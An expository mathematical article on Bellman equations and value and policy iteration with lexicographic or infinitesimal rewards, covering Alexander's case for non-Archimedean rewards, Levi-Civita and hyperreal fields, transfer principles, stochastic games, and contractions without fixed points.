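# Bellman equations and value iteration with infinitesimal or lexicographic rewards

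## Rewards, values and numbers with infinitesimals

A Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, relates the value of a situation to the values of the situations that can follow it. Bellman equations underlie dynamic programming and much of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. Value iteration solves them by repeatedly putting a guess into the right-hand side and using the result as the next guess.

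The textbook theory assumes that rewards are real numbers. This rules out a kind of reward that a designer may want, in which no amount of one good makes up for any loss of another. Such rewards can be expressed as vectors that the agent compares entry by entry, or in a number system with infinitesimals, which are positive numbers smaller than 1/n for every ordinary whole number n. Both options keep the arithmetic that a Bellman equation needs, but they lose some of the properties of the reals that its solution relies on.

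### A machine with two states

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. For example, suppose a machine is either running or broken. While it is running, the operator can choose a slow shift, which yields 1 unit of output and leaves the machine running, or a fast shift, which yields 2 units but breaks the machine with probability 1/2. When it is broken, the operator can only choose a repair shift, which yields nothing and gets the machine running again.

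A policy assigns an action to each state, so the choice here is between "always slow" and "always fast". A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward k steps ahead count γ^k times as much as the same reward now. Let γ = 1/2. The value function of a policy is the expected discounted sum of future rewards from each state. For always slow, a running machine is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, and a broken one is worth half of that, 1, because the repair costs one step. For always fast, write x for the value of a running machine, so that a broken one is worth x/2. Then

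x = 2 + ½ (½ · x + ½ · x/2) = 2 + 3x/8,

which gives x = 3.2 for running and 1.6 for broken. Always fast is the better policy from both states.

The optimal value function V satisfies the Bellman equation

V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

where r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′, and the sum runs over next states s′. In the running state the bracket is 1 + ½ · 3.2 = 2.6 for the slow shift and 2 + ½ · 2.4 = 3.2 for the fast one. The maximum is 3.2, as it should be. The Bellman operator T is the map that takes any guess and returns the right-hand side. From a guess of zero everywhere, repeated use of T gives (2, 0), (2.5, 1), (2.875, 1.25) and then about (3.03, 1.44) for the two states. The larger of the two errors goes from 3.2 to 1.6, 0.7, 0.35 and 0.17.

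### Why iteration works when rewards are real

The errors shrink at that pace for a general reason. Measure the distance ‖V − W‖ between two guesses by their largest gap at any state. For any one action, the brackets computed from V and from W differ by γ times an average of gaps, hence by at most γ‖V − W‖. If two lists of numbers differ by at most d in every entry, their maxima also differ by at most d. So

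‖TV − TW‖ ≤ γ‖V − W‖.

The rest is Banach's fixed-point theorem. Let V₀ be the first guess and d the distance from V₀ to TV₀. The nth iterate and its successor are then at most γ^n d apart, so any two iterates from the nth onward are at most γ^n d + γ^(n+1) d + … = γ^n d/δ apart, where δ = 1 − γ. This bound eventually drops below any positive real number, so the iterates form a Cauchy sequence. The reals are complete, which means that every Cauchy sequence has a limit, and since T is continuous, the limit is a fixed point. It is the only one, because if V and W were both fixed points, the inequality would give ‖V − W‖ ≤ γ‖V − W‖, which forces the distance to be zero. *A Tutorial Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds that this fixed point equals the optimal value function.

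In *Fixed-Points for Quantitative Equational Logics*, Mardare, Panangaden and Plotkin (2021) suggest that the Bellman equation is perhaps the most common application of Banach's theorem. They treat a fixed policy and multiply rewards by 1 − γ to keep all values between 0 and 1, but the contraction factor is still γ. *CertRL* (2020) carries out the argument in Coq, a proof assistant that checked the steps by computer.

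Two properties used in this argument, completeness and the convergence of γ^n to 0, depend on the number system. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) shows why completeness matters with the map x ↦ x/2 on the numbers greater than 0 and at most 1. The map halves every distance, but its iterates approach 0, which is not in the set, so it has no fixed point. The second property holds in the reals, but with infinitesimals (1/2)^n stays above every infinitesimal for every ordinary n, and value iteration can fail for that reason. The contraction inequality and the uniqueness argument use only sums, products and comparisons, so they still hold when the numbers change.

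### Priority without an exchange rate

Now suppose that every breakdown injures a worker. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty c for each breakdown. Let a fast shift break the machine with probability p, and compare one fast shift, followed by slow shifts for ever, with slow shifts throughout. The first plan is worth

2 − pc + ½ [ (1 − p) · 2 + p · 1 ] = 3 − p (c + ½),

and the second is worth 2. The fast shift therefore wins whenever c < 1/p − ½. At p = 1/2 any penalty above 1.5 deters it. At p = 1/1000 the penalty must exceed 999.5. Whatever c the designer writes down beforehand, there is a machine reliable enough that the optimal policy accepts the injuries for the sake of the output.

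For one known machine, a large enough penalty exists. The problem arises when the designer must set the reward before knowing the environment, or wants the same reward to work across many environments. Some designers would accept a trade at the thousand-to-one rate anyway. Absolute priority is for those who would not. It is a strong requirement, because the slow shift must be better for every p above zero.

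Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, illustrate lexicographic rewards with a four-step planning problem in which leaving certain states carries a 0.1 probability of an unsafe event. From one starting state, the optimal plan goes left because it is safer, giving up a high reward on the right. From another, both directions are equally safe, so the plan goes right for the reward. The agent has to track both the probability of staying safe and the expected reward, and it compares expected rewards only when the probabilities of staying safe are equal. In their other, more everyday example, reaching a goal comes first and saving time second.

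This rule is the lexicographic order. It compares two vectors at the first entry where they differ, and the vector with the larger entry there is larger. Shakerinava and colleagues recall that no real-valued function can reproduce this order on pairs of real numbers. If a function u did, then for each real number a, u(a, 0) would be less than u(a, 1), so some rational number would lie between them. When a < a′, u(a, 1) would also be less than u(a′, 0), so the intervals for different values of a would not overlap, and each would contain a different rational. There would then be at least as many rationals as reals, which is false.

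The proof needs a continuum of possible first entries. If the first entry is only a verdict, permitted or forbidden, a real-valued function can represent the ordering by compressing the second entry into the range from 0 to 1 and adding 1 for permitted actions. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) works in this setting, with a function that compresses an agent's own values so that permission takes precedence. Two verdicts are not enough for probabilistic harm, because the risk p in the machine above can be any number from 0 to 1, and a designer who always wants to prefer the lower risk needs the whole continuum.

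### Alexander's case for richer rewards

Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, argues for the change of number system from a different starting point. The real numbers have the Archimedean property, meaning that for any positive r, however small, and any y, some whole-number multiple of r exceeds y. Alexander extends this property to collections of items that can't be added together, but in which some items are "significantly less" than others. Such a collection is Archimedean if, for every infinite sequence x₀, x₁, x₂, … in which each item is significantly less than the next, any given item y in the collection is significantly less than some item in the sequence.

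He then proves that real numbers cannot accurately measure a collection that lacks this property. A measurement is accurate in his sense if there is some fixed r > 0 such that one item is significantly less than another exactly when its number is lower by at least r. Without the property, the collection contains an infinite sequence in which each item is significantly less than the next, and an item y that is not significantly less than any of them. If the measurement were accurate, the numbers in the sequence would rise by at least r at each step and eventually exceed y's number by at least r. Then y would be significantly less than some item in the sequence, which is a contradiction.

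Alexander's medical example starts from a survey of preference-based learning by Wirth and colleagues (2017), which notes that a cancer treatment should avoid the patient's death above all else, but that standard algorithms can't handle an infinitely negative reward, so the designer has to pick an arbitrary finite one. Alexander imagines a robotic surgeon with a series of bad procedures, each significantly worse than the last and all significantly better than killing the patient. No assignment of real rewards preserves both kinds of gap. He also offers a mathematical task for readers who doubt that surgery has this structure. The agent writes down formal theories and receives larger rewards for stronger ones. Each theory in an endless series proves the consistency of the one before, and one further theory proves the consistency of all of them.

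Alexander uses an example with two buttons to argue that a very large finite number cannot stand in for an infinite reward. The red button always gives a reward of 1. The blue button gives an infinite reward on presses number 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and otherwise nothing. Suppose the infinite reward is replaced by a million. After press number 2^20, the next blue reward is 1,048,576 presses away, and the same number of red presses gives more than a million in total, so the approximation makes the wrong button look better. A critic can let the substitute grow with the waiting time, but Alexander replies that this amounts to writing the right answer into the reward by hand, which is possible only because the example is so simple. He counts rewards without discounting. Because the blue button's reward depends on the history of presses, turning the example into an MDP requires including the press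 count in the state, which makes the set of states infinite.

Alexander's theorem does not establish all that he concludes from it. A real-valued function can preserve the order of the surgeon's options, for example by scoring the bad procedures −1/2, −3/4, −7/8 and so on, and death −1, but it cannot preserve a minimum gap between them. Order is enough if the surgeon simply picks the best available option. Gaps matter when outcomes come with probabilities or accumulate over time, and in an MDP they do both. Alexander's larger conclusion, that reinforcement learning with real rewards will probably not lead to artificial general intelligence, also depends on the premise that an agent can only handle a task if its reward signal faithfully expresses the task's structure. He argues that a general agent should be able to comprehend and attempt such tasks, which is plausible, but an agent might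 do that while learning from a cruder signal.

He proposes two remedies. The first is preference-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives comparisons between actions or sequences of actions instead of numerical rewards. The second keeps numerical rewards but uses a different kind of number for them.

### The number systems

Lexicographic vectors are the simplest candidate. They add entry by entry, so (3, −2) + (−3, 5) = (0, 3). The vector (1, −1000) is greater than (0, 1,000,000) because its first entry is larger. Vectors can be multiplied by a real number, such as a probability or a discount factor, so ½ · (3, −2) = (1.5, −1). The order does not define a product of two vectors.

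Hyperreal numbers can be multiplied and divided. A hyperreal is an infinite sequence of real numbers, with arithmetic done term by term, and two sequences count as equal if they agree at "almost all" positions. *Completeness of the Leibniz Field and Rigorousness of Infinitesimal Calculus* (2011) lists the basic examples: ⟨1/n⟩, the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, is a positive infinitesimal, ⟨n⟩ is infinitely large, and ⟨r + 1/n⟩ is finite and infinitely close to the real number r. If ε stands for ⟨1/n⟩, then ⟨3 + 1/n⟩ + ⟨2⟩ = 5 + ε, and ⟨3 + 1/n⟩ · ⟨1/n⟩ = 3ε + ε². 1000ε is less than 1/100 because 1000/n is less than 1/100 at every position after the 100,000th. Every first-order law of the reals, meaning one about numbers and not about arbitrary sets of numbers, also holds for the hyperreals.

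Whether the sequence −1, 1, −1, 1, … is positive or negative depends on whether the even or the odd positions count as "almost all" of them. A free ultrafilter settles every such case. It is a collection of "large" sets of positions that contains exactly one of each set and its complement, the overlap of any two of its members, and every superset of a member, but no finite set. Logicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist, but nobody can concretely exhibit one. Alexander concludes that this severely limits, and perhaps ruins, the practical use of hyperreal rewards, though they remain useful for proving theorems about agents. His objection applies to the hyperreals as a whole. A program that handles only expressions such as 3 + 2ε avoids the problem, because comparing two such expressions gives the same result at all but finitely many positions.

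Those expressions have a home of their own in the Levi-Civita field. Its elements are series in powers of ε, with real coefficients and rational exponents, and below any bound only finitely many exponents occur. The sum of 2 + 3ε and 1 − 5ε is 3 − 2ε. Their product is

(2 + 3ε)(1 − 5ε) = 2 − 10ε + 3ε − 15ε² = 2 − 7ε − 15ε².

The sign of a series is the sign of its leading coefficient, the one with the lowest exponent, as in *Dual Cheeger constant for weighted graphs over ordered fields* (2022). The product above is less than 2 because subtracting 2 from it leaves a series that begins with −7ε. Alexander works with formal Laurent series, which allow only whole-number exponents, but his comparisons also hold here. For example, 999999ε⁵ is less than 0.00001ε⁴ because its exponent is higher. A computer can store any finite number of terms of such a series.

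*On a Lebesgue-like integral over the Levi-Civita field R* (Restrepo Borrero and Shamseddine, 2025) describes the field as the smallest non-Archimedean extension of the reals that is both real closed (positive elements have square roots, and polynomials of odd degree have roots) and Cauchy complete. Cauchy sequences therefore have limits, but a bounded set need not have a least upper bound. For example, the set of infinitesimals is bounded above by 1 but has no least upper bound. Such a bound could not be infinitesimal, since its double would be a larger infinitesimal, and it could not be anything bigger, since its half would still be an upper bound. The reals have both kinds of completeness, and arguments about optimal values often use whichever is more convenient.

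Alexander finds Laurent series fairly practical for simple environments and thinks they suffice for the cancer case. He doubts that they are enough for a general agent, because the sequence 1/ε, 1/ε², 1/ε³, … eventually exceeds any given element, whereas no such sequence eventually exceeds the strength of every formal theory. He prefers the surreal numbers, which contain all the other systems, though he hesitates to call them practical. A designer with a short list of ranked objectives does not need the surreal numbers.

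### Pairs and infinitesimals compared

With two objectives, the pair (a, b) and the number a + bε are two notations for the same thing, as long as we never multiply two such numbers. Sums match, since (a + bε) + (a′ + b′ε) = (a + a′) + (b + b′)ε, and so do real multiples. The order is also the same, because the difference (a − a′) + (b − b′)ε has the sign of a − a′ unless that is zero, and then the sign of b − b′, which is the lexicographic rule. A Bellman equation with real probabilities and a real discount factor uses only sums, real multiples and comparisons, so it has the same solutions in either notation. Here a is the level-1 value and b is the level-2 value. If two actions have exactly equal level-1 values, their level-2 values break the tie.

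Pairs cannot represent all products and quotients of these numbers. The product of a + bε and c + dε is ac + (ad + bc)ε + bdε², which needs a third level, and further products need more. Division gives 1/ε, an infinite number that no pair represents. This matters only when an infinitesimal appears somewhere other than in the rewards. If the discount factor γ is 1 − ε, then a constant reward of ε per step has the total value ε/(1 − γ) = ε/ε = 1, so a level-2 reward produces a level-1 value. This cannot happen with lexicographic vectors, because their entries never mix.

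### Which objective gets the infinitesimal

For safety to outrank the task, the task reward must be infinitesimal relative to the safety penalty. In the machine example, each injury has a penalty of 1 and each unit of output has a reward of ε. An alternative, closer to what Alexander has in mind for the patient's death, is to give each injury an infinite penalty of 1/ε and each unit of output a reward of 1. The two versions are equivalent because multiplying every reward and penalty in the second by ε gives the first without changing any comparison.

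An easy mistake is to reverse this and attach ε to the penalty, perhaps because injuries are rare. The table gives rounded values of a running machine under three rewards, with γ = 1/2. Under the always-fast policy, the expected discounted output is 2/(½ + p/4) and the expected discounted number of injuries is p/(½ + p/4).

| Reward | Always slow | Always fast, p = 1/2 | Always fast, p = 1/1000 |
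|---|---|---|---|
| output − 100 · injuries | 2 | −76.8 | 3.80 |
| ε · output − injuries | 2ε | −0.8 + 3.2ε | −0.002 + 3.998ε |
| output − ε · injuries | 2 | 3.2 − 0.8ε | 3.998 − 0.002ε |

With the real penalty of 100, the better policy changes from slow to fast as the machine becomes more reliable. With output at level 2, always slow is better in both columns, and would be at any positive p. With injuries at level 2, always fast is better in both columns, and would be even if every fast shift broke the machine, because its output would be 8/3, compared with 2 for always slow. An infinitesimal safety penalty only breaks ties between policies with equal output. If the operator could run the slow shift with or without a guard rail at the same output, the best policy under the third reward would use the rail, but not if the rail reduced output by a millionth of a unit.

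## Whether a value function exists

The uniqueness part of Banach's fixed-point theorem holds over any ordered field, but the existence part relies on limits, which may not exist once there are infinitesimals.

In a field with infinitesimals, a value cannot always be defined as the limit of a discounted sum. With γ = 1/2, a machine that always runs slow shifts is worth 2 in the reals. In the Levi-Civita field, the partial sums 1, 3/2, 7/4, … all stay more than ε below 2, so they do not converge to 2. They have no other limit either, because such sums are not even a Cauchy sequence in a field with infinitesimals, as Propp (2012) points out in *Real Analysis in Reverse*. But the equation V = 1 + ½V still has the solution 2, which takes one division to find. With finitely many states and actions, linear algebra can replace the limit, and the Bellman equation has exactly one solution in every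 ordered field, complete or not.

### The value of a single policy

Take any ordered field and an MDP with n states and finitely many actions. The rewards, the transition probabilities and γ can all be elements of the field, as long as 0 ≤ γ < 1 and the probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1. A stationary policy, whose choice depends only on the current state, then has a vector r of expected rewards and an n × n matrix P of transition probabilities. Its value function should satisfy

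V = r + γPV, or equivalently (I − γP)V = r,

where I is the identity matrix. These are n linear equations in n unknowns. Gaussian elimination uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so it works in any field, and it finds exactly one solution if I − γP is invertible. A square matrix is invertible if it sends only the zero vector to zero. So we need to show that x = γPx forces x = 0.

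Let i be the state where |x_i| is largest, and call this largest value m. It exists because the list of states is finite. Then

m = |x_i| = γ |Σ_j P_ij x_j| ≤ γ Σ_j P_ij |x_j| ≤ γm.

So (1 − γ)m ≤ 0. Since 1 − γ is positive, m = 0, and x is the zero vector. Every stationary policy therefore has exactly one value function, if we define it as the solution of the linear equations rather than as the limit of a sum.

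If γ and the probabilities are real, elimination only ever multiplies the rewards by real numbers. The levels then stay separate, and the argument works equally well for lexicographic vectors. This changes when an infinitesimal enters the probabilities. Suppose that a machine earns 1 per step and after each step fails for good with probability ε. With γ = 1/2 its value satisfies V = 1 + ½(1 − ε)V, so

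V = 2/(1 + ε) = 2 − 2ε + 2ε² − 2ε³ + …

Two levels of input have produced infinitely many levels of output. The answer is still a ratio of two polynomials in ε, and such ratios form an ordered field, which Propp uses as his first concrete example of a field with infinitesimals. This field is not even Cauchy complete. The partial sums of 1 + ε + ε²/2 + ε³/6 + … get closer together than any positive element of the field, but no ratio of polynomials is their limit, though that limit is never required for an MDP with finitely many states.

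### Why policy iteration stops

Policy iteration computes a policy's exact value, switches to better actions, and repeats until nothing improves. To show that it works here, we need to know that switching to a better action in one state cannot lower the value of another. In the reals, this follows from the formula

(I − γP)⁻¹ = I + γP + γ²P² + …,

in which every term is non-negative. With infinitesimals the series generally fails to converge, but the inverse still has no negative entries. Suppose (I − γP)x = b, where no entry of b is negative. This time let i be the state where x_i is smallest, and call this smallest value m. Then

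m = x_i = b_i + γ Σ_j P_ij x_j ≥ γm,

so (1 − γ)m ≥ 0 and m ≥ 0. No entry of x is negative. Taking b to be 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere gives the columns of the inverse one at a time. Moreover, since x = b + γPx, each entry of x is at least as large as the matching entry of b.

Now let V be the value of the current policy. In every state where some action gives a larger bracket r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) than V(s), switch to the action with the largest bracket. Leave the other states alone. Write r′ and P′ for the rewards and transitions of the new policy and V′ for its value, and let b = r′ + γP′V − V. This is the gain from using the new action once and then going back to the old policy. It is positive wherever the policy has changed and zero elsewhere. Subtracting (I − γP′)V from both sides of (I − γP′)V′ = r′ gives

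(I − γP′)(V′ − V) = r′ + γP′V − V = b.

By the previous paragraph, V′ − V is at least b in every state, so the new policy is no worse in any state and strictly better in every state where it switched.

A model with n states and k actions in each has k^n deterministic stationary policies. In each round no value falls and at least one rises, so no policy repeats and the procedure must stop. It stops only when no action gives more than V(s) in any state s. The policy's own action gives exactly V(s), so V(s) is then the maximum of the brackets. V therefore satisfies the Bellman equation, which proves that a solution exists.

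Uniqueness follows as in the reals: the largest gap d between two solutions would satisfy d ≤ γd, so it is zero.

The solution is also the best value that any stationary policy can achieve, including a randomised one. If V solves the Bellman equation, then V ≥ r + γPV for the rewards r and transition matrix P of every such policy, because an average over actions cannot exceed the maximum. Subtracting the equation for the policy's own value, v = r + γPv, gives (I − γP)(V − v) ≥ 0, which implies that V ≥ v in every state.

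### An example with rewards of 1 and ε

A robot works at two sites, A and B, and γ = 1/2. At A it has three options:

- rest, for a reward of 1000ε, and remain at A
- work, for a reward of 1, and remain at A
- work for a reward of 1 and then move to B.

At B, the robot can stay for a reward of 1 + ε or return to A for a reward of 0. The table shows policy iteration starting from a bad policy, in which the robot rests at A and returns from B. The last five columns give the bracket for each action, computed from the two values in the same row.

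| Policy at A, B | V(A) | V(B) | rest | work | move | stay | return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rest, return | 2000ε | 1000ε | 2000ε | 1 + 1000ε | 1 + 500ε | 1 + 501ε | 1000ε |
| work, stay | 2 | 2 + 2ε | 1 + 1000ε | 2 | 2 + ε | 2 + 2ε | 1 |
| move, stay | 2 + ε | 2 + 2ε | 1 + 1000.5ε | 2 + 0.5ε | 2 + ε | 2 + 2ε | 1 + 0.5ε |

In the first row, working and moving tie at level 1, and working scores higher at level 2. This is a mistake caused by the starting policy, under which the robot would only rest at A and leave B, so A looks better than B. The second row uses the values of a policy that stays at B, where each step yields an extra ε. Working and moving still tie at level 1, but moving now scores higher at level 2. In the third row, no action improves on the current policy, so the procedure stops after evaluating three of the six possible policies.

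Each comparison was exact. A program that stored 2 + ε as a floating-point number, with ε set to 10⁻²⁰, would round it to 2 and never find the last improvement. Storing the two coefficients separately avoids the problem.

### Transferring the theorem from the reals

Mathematical logic offers a second proof, which starts from the theorem for the reals and carries it over. Consider an MDP with one state and two actions. The theorem for this case is that for all numbers r₁, r₂ and γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1, there is exactly one v such that

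v ≥ r₁ + γv, v ≥ r₂ + γv, and either v = r₁ + γv or v = r₂ + γv.

This is a first-order statement, because "for all" and "there is" range only over numbers. For any fixed number of states and actions, the theorem is a longer statement of the same kind, with one variable for each reward, probability and value. Banach's fixed-point theorem proves that statement for the reals. The hyperreals satisfy the same first-order statements as the reals, so it is true for them too.

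It is also true in every real closed field because, as nLab's *real closed field* explains, these fields satisfy the same first-order statements as the reals. The Levi-Civita field is real closed. The field of ratios of polynomials in ε is not, because it contains no square root of ε, but every ordered field has a real closed extension, so the Bellman equation has a solution in the extension. This solution lies in the original field. If we fix an action that attains the maximum in each state, the values solve linear equations with coefficients in the original field, and solving these by elimination uses only field operations.

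Transfer proves that the value function exists, but not that value iteration converges to it. For each fixed k, the bound "after k rounds of value iteration, the error is at most γ^k times the original error" is a first-order statement, so it transfers. Convergence also requires the error to fall below any given positive number after some ordinary whole number of rounds. That requirement is not first-order, because no formula in the language of ordered fields picks out the ordinary whole numbers.

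Hyperreals allow a stronger kind of transfer. *An introduction to analysis on linearly ordered extensions of ℝ* explains that analysts who use them can work only with internal sets and functions, which have the same first-order properties as their real counterparts. The theorem can then be stated once for every whole number n of states, and after transfer n can be an infinite hyperreal whole number. Fields of the Levi-Civita type have no internal objects, so mathematicians have to look for the right hypotheses for each theorem of calculus separately.

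### Why games need roots

Economists and game theorists have used this kind of transfer for half a century. A stochastic game is an MDP with several players, who act simultaneously in each state. In *The Asymptotic Theory of Stochastic Games*, Bewley and Kohlberg (1976) studied two-player, zero-sum stochastic games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and how their value changes as the interest rate used for discounting approaches zero. They proved that for small positive rates the value is a series in a fractional power of the rate, such as its square root. Their main proof applies Tarski's principle for real closed fields, the same principle that carried the Bellman equation from the reals to the Levi-Civita field.

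A small game shows where the fractional powers come from. In each round, two players choose whether to wait or act. If both wait, they play another round. If exactly one acts, player 1 receives 1 from player 2 and the game ends. If both act, the game ends and nobody pays. Let V be the value of the game to player 1, who waits with probability x. Player 1's expected payoff is

xγV + (1 − x) if player 2 waits, and x if player 2 acts.

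The first payoff falls as x rises and the second increases, so player 1 can guarantee the most by making them equal. This gives x = 1/(2 − γV). The guaranteed payoff is x, so V is also 1/(2 − γV), and

γV² − 2V + 1 = 0.

Only one root is at most 1, the largest payment in the game. With δ = 1 − γ, it is

V = (1 − √δ)/γ = 1/(1 + √δ).

At γ = 1/2 the value is 2 − √2, or about 0.586, even though every number defining the game is rational. If δ is the infinitesimal ε, the value is 1/(1 + √ε) = 1 − √ε + ε − …. No Laurent series in ε equals this value, because the expansion has fractional exponents.

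The quadratic does not arise in an MDP because the decision-maker can always do as well with a definite action as with a random one. There are finitely many ways to choose a definite action in each state, and once one is fixed, the equation is linear in V. In the game, player 1 must randomise, and the right probability x depends on V, so the equation contains the product of the two unknowns. Neyman (2001), in *Real Algebraic Tools in Stochastic Games*, writes out the conditions for a general discounted game, which contain such products of strategies and values throughout.

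Puiseux series are Laurent series in a fractional power of the variable, such as ε^(1/2) or ε^(1/3), so the exponents in each series share a common denominator. With real coefficients, they form a real closed field inside the Levi-Civita field, so they contain all the roots that a game can require. Neyman proves Bewley and Kohlberg's theorem by a related route. The discount rate, the players' strategies and the values of a game satisfy a finite list of polynomial equations and inequalities. By the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem, the strategies can be eliminated, which leaves a finite list of polynomial conditions on the rate and the values alone. Functions defined by such conditions have convergent Puiseux series near zero. The series therefore give the correct values for small enough real rates, and the value of the game is eventually monotonic as the rate approaches zero.

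The smaller fields are enough for MDPs. Shamseddine and Berz note that the Laurent series form the smallest non-Archimedean extension of the reals that is complete in its order and whose levels have real exponents. The Levi-Civita field adds roots, which finite MDPs do not require.

### A spurious value on an infinite chain

The finite proof used the largest entry of a list. An infinite list may not have one, and with infinitesimals it may not even have a least upper bound.

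In a chain of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … where a single action moves from each state to the next with zero reward, the value should be zero everywhere. The Bellman equation is V(s_n) = γV(s_(n+1)), and its solutions are V(s_n) = cγ^(−n) for any constant c. In the reals, a solution with c ≠ 0 is unbounded, so the usual requirement that value functions be bounded rules it out.

Now let c = ε and γ = 1/2. The values are ε, 2ε, 4ε, 8ε and so on. Each is infinitesimal, because 2^n is an ordinary number for every ordinary n, so the function is below every positive real number. It is bounded and satisfies the Bellman equation, even though no reward ever arrives. Each state has value only because the next state has twice as much.

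The uniqueness argument fails here because the gaps between the two solutions are ε, 2ε, 4ε, …, and these, like the set of all infinitesimals, have no least upper bound. The argument requires such a bound d, so that d ≤ γd implies d = 0.

Requiring each coefficient to be bounded restores uniqueness. Write V(s_n) as a series in ε, and let v_q(n) be the real coefficient of ε^q. Since γ is real, the Bellman equation splits into a separate real equation for each exponent,

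v_q(n) = γ v_q(n + 1), so v_q(n) = v_q(0) γ^(−n).

If some real number bounds v_q(n) for all n, then v_q(0) = 0. If every exponent q has such a bound, which may depend on q, the only solution is V = 0. The spurious solution has no such bound at level 2, where its coefficients are 1, 2, 4, 8, …. Requiring V to stay below some element of the field was too weak because a bound at level 1 does not limit the coefficients at level 2.

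Transfer also excludes the spurious solution in the hyperreals. It extends the chain to states s_N with infinite index N, and an internal value function must satisfy the equation there too. For large enough N, ε2^N exceeds any proposed bound. An internal bounded solution on the extended chain must be zero, as in the reals.

### When the value itself is missing

The first chain had a correct value, zero, but a problem with a second action may have no optimal value at all. Suppose that in state s_n the agent can either continue for no reward or stop and collect nεγ^(−n). All of these rewards are infinitesimal. Discounted to s₀, stopping at s_n is worth γ^n · nεγ^(−n) = nε, so waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that never stops gets nothing. Real rewards can also create this situation, but if the attainable values have an upper bound, their least upper bound serves as the optimal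 value. The numbers ε, 2ε, 3ε, … have upper bounds but no least upper bound, so s₀ has no optimal value.

The Bellman equation still has many solutions. If U is greater than every nε, then V(s_n) = Uγ^(−n) is a solution, since continuing is worth exactly V(s_n) and stopping is worth less. For example, U can be √ε, √ε/2 or √ε/4. Every such U is more than the agent can get by any plan, and there is no smallest such U. So finding a solution to the Bellman equation does not prove that a value exists.

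A chain without any choices can also lack a value in the Levi-Civita field. Number the states from 1, and let the reward in state s_t be ε^(1/t), so that the rewards are ε, ε^(1/2), ε^(1/3) and so on. Each is an infinitesimal element of the field. The discounted sum from s₁ should be

ε + γε^(1/2) + γ²ε^(1/3) + γ³ε^(1/4) + …

But the sum is not an element of the Levi-Civita field, because infinitely many of its exponents (1, 1/2, 1/3, …) are at most 1, and the field allows only finitely many exponents up to any given bound. The usual more general series do not help either, because they need a lowest exponent to have a sign, and this sum has no lowest exponent.

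Here too the Bellman equation V(s_t) = ε^(1/t) + γV(s_(t+1)) has infinitely many solutions, because any choice of V(s₁) determines the other values through V(s_(t+1)) = (V(s_t) − ε^(1/t))/γ. None of these solutions has bounded coefficients. If one did, the coefficient of ε^(1/k) in its V(s₁) would be γ^(k−1) for every k, so V(s₁) would be the forbidden sum.

To guarantee a solution on a chain, the designer needs a further restriction on the exponents. *Spaces of measurable functions on the Levi-Civita field* (2019) calls a sequence regular if only finitely many of the exponents that occur anywhere in it lie below any given bound. If the reward sequence is regular and its coefficients at each exponent are bounded, the discounted sum at each exponent is a convergent real series, and no new exponents appear. The sums therefore define values in the field, and these values are the only solution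 with bounded coefficients. Rewards with a fixed finite list of levels, such as a + bε, are always regular, so a designer with two or three ranked objectives only has to check that the coefficients are bounded.

We can use the hyperreals to assign a value even to the chain with rewards ε^(1/t). For real x between 0 and 1, the sum x + γx^(1/2) + γ²x^(1/3) + … converges and defines a function of x. Transfer extends this function to hyperreal x, and the chain's value is the extended function evaluated at x = ε. However, this value includes contributions from infinitely distant states, which the original chain does not have.

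### Contractions without fixed points

Unlike the finite theorem, Banach's theorem does not extend to other ordered fields. Propp proves that the reals are the only ordered field in which every map f from the field to itself with |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ c|x − y|, for some constant c < 1 in the field, has a fixed point. Teismann had written a similar article on theorems that characterise completeness, and *72 + 42* (Deveau and Teismann, 2014) later listed 72 statements equivalent to completeness and 42 equivalent to the Archimedean property. The equivalence between completeness and the fixed-point property is special to ordered fields. Kobzash (2018), in *Fixed points and completeness in metric and generalized metric spaces*, notes that on some incomplete metric spaces every contraction has a fixed point.

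For fields with infinitesimals, Propp adapts a construction by George Lowther. The map halves every infinite number and sends each finite x to

f(x) = x + ½ (1 − x/(1 + |x|)).

The bracket is always positive, so f moves every finite number upwards. It also moves every infinite number, because it halves them, so f has no fixed point. It brings points closer together, but only slightly when they are far from zero. It shrinks the gap between 100 and 101 by about one part in 20,000, and the effect weakens further out. A single contraction constant that works for all finite numbers must therefore be infinitely close to 1, and Propp uses 1 − 1/(2ω²), where ω is infinite.

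In some fields, this example has no bearing on a designer who uses γ = 0.99. *A common generalization of metric, ultrametric and topological fixed point theorems* (Kuhlmann and Kuhlmann, 2013) proves that a contraction f has a fixed point if its constant is not infinitely close to 1 and the field satisfies a strong form of completeness, in which every nested family of closed bounded intervals has a point in common. The proof begins like Banach's, with nested intervals around the iterates. In the reals, these intervals shrink to a single point. Here they may have many points in common, and f may still move such a point, but only by a distance that is infinitesimal compared with how far it moved the starting point. The argument then restarts from the new point and continues through as many stages as the field requires. Saharon Shelah had shown that every ordered field is contained in one with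 this completeness property. *Symmetrically complete ordered sets, abelian groups and fields* (2013) proves that all such fields are real closed fields of power series.

The Levi-Civita field is not among them, and in this field contractions can fail even with a constant of 1/2. Consider the formal series

z = 1 + ε^(1/2) + ε^(2/3) + ε^(3/4) + …,

which is not in the field because infinitely many of its exponents are below 1. Given an element x of the field, let q be the lowest exponent at which x and z have different coefficients. This q must be less than 1, since otherwise x would contain infinitely many exponents below 1 as well. Define f(x) as the part of z with exponents up to and including q. It has finitely many terms, so it belongs to the field. For example, f(0) = 1, f(1) = 1 + ε^(1/2), and f(1 + ε^(1/2)) = 1 + ε^(1/2) + ε^(2/3).

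No x is a fixed point, because f(x) agrees with z at the exponent q and x does not. To check that f is a contraction, let x and y be two elements. If both first differ from z at the same exponent, then f(x) = f(y). Otherwise, suppose x differs first, at q. Then x and y differ from each other at q, while f(x) and f(y) agree at every exponent up to and including q. The gap between f(x) and f(y) is therefore infinitesimal compared with the gap between x and y, and so less than half of it. The Levi-Civita field is Cauchy complete and has roots, but f still has no fixed point there because the field does not contain the series z.

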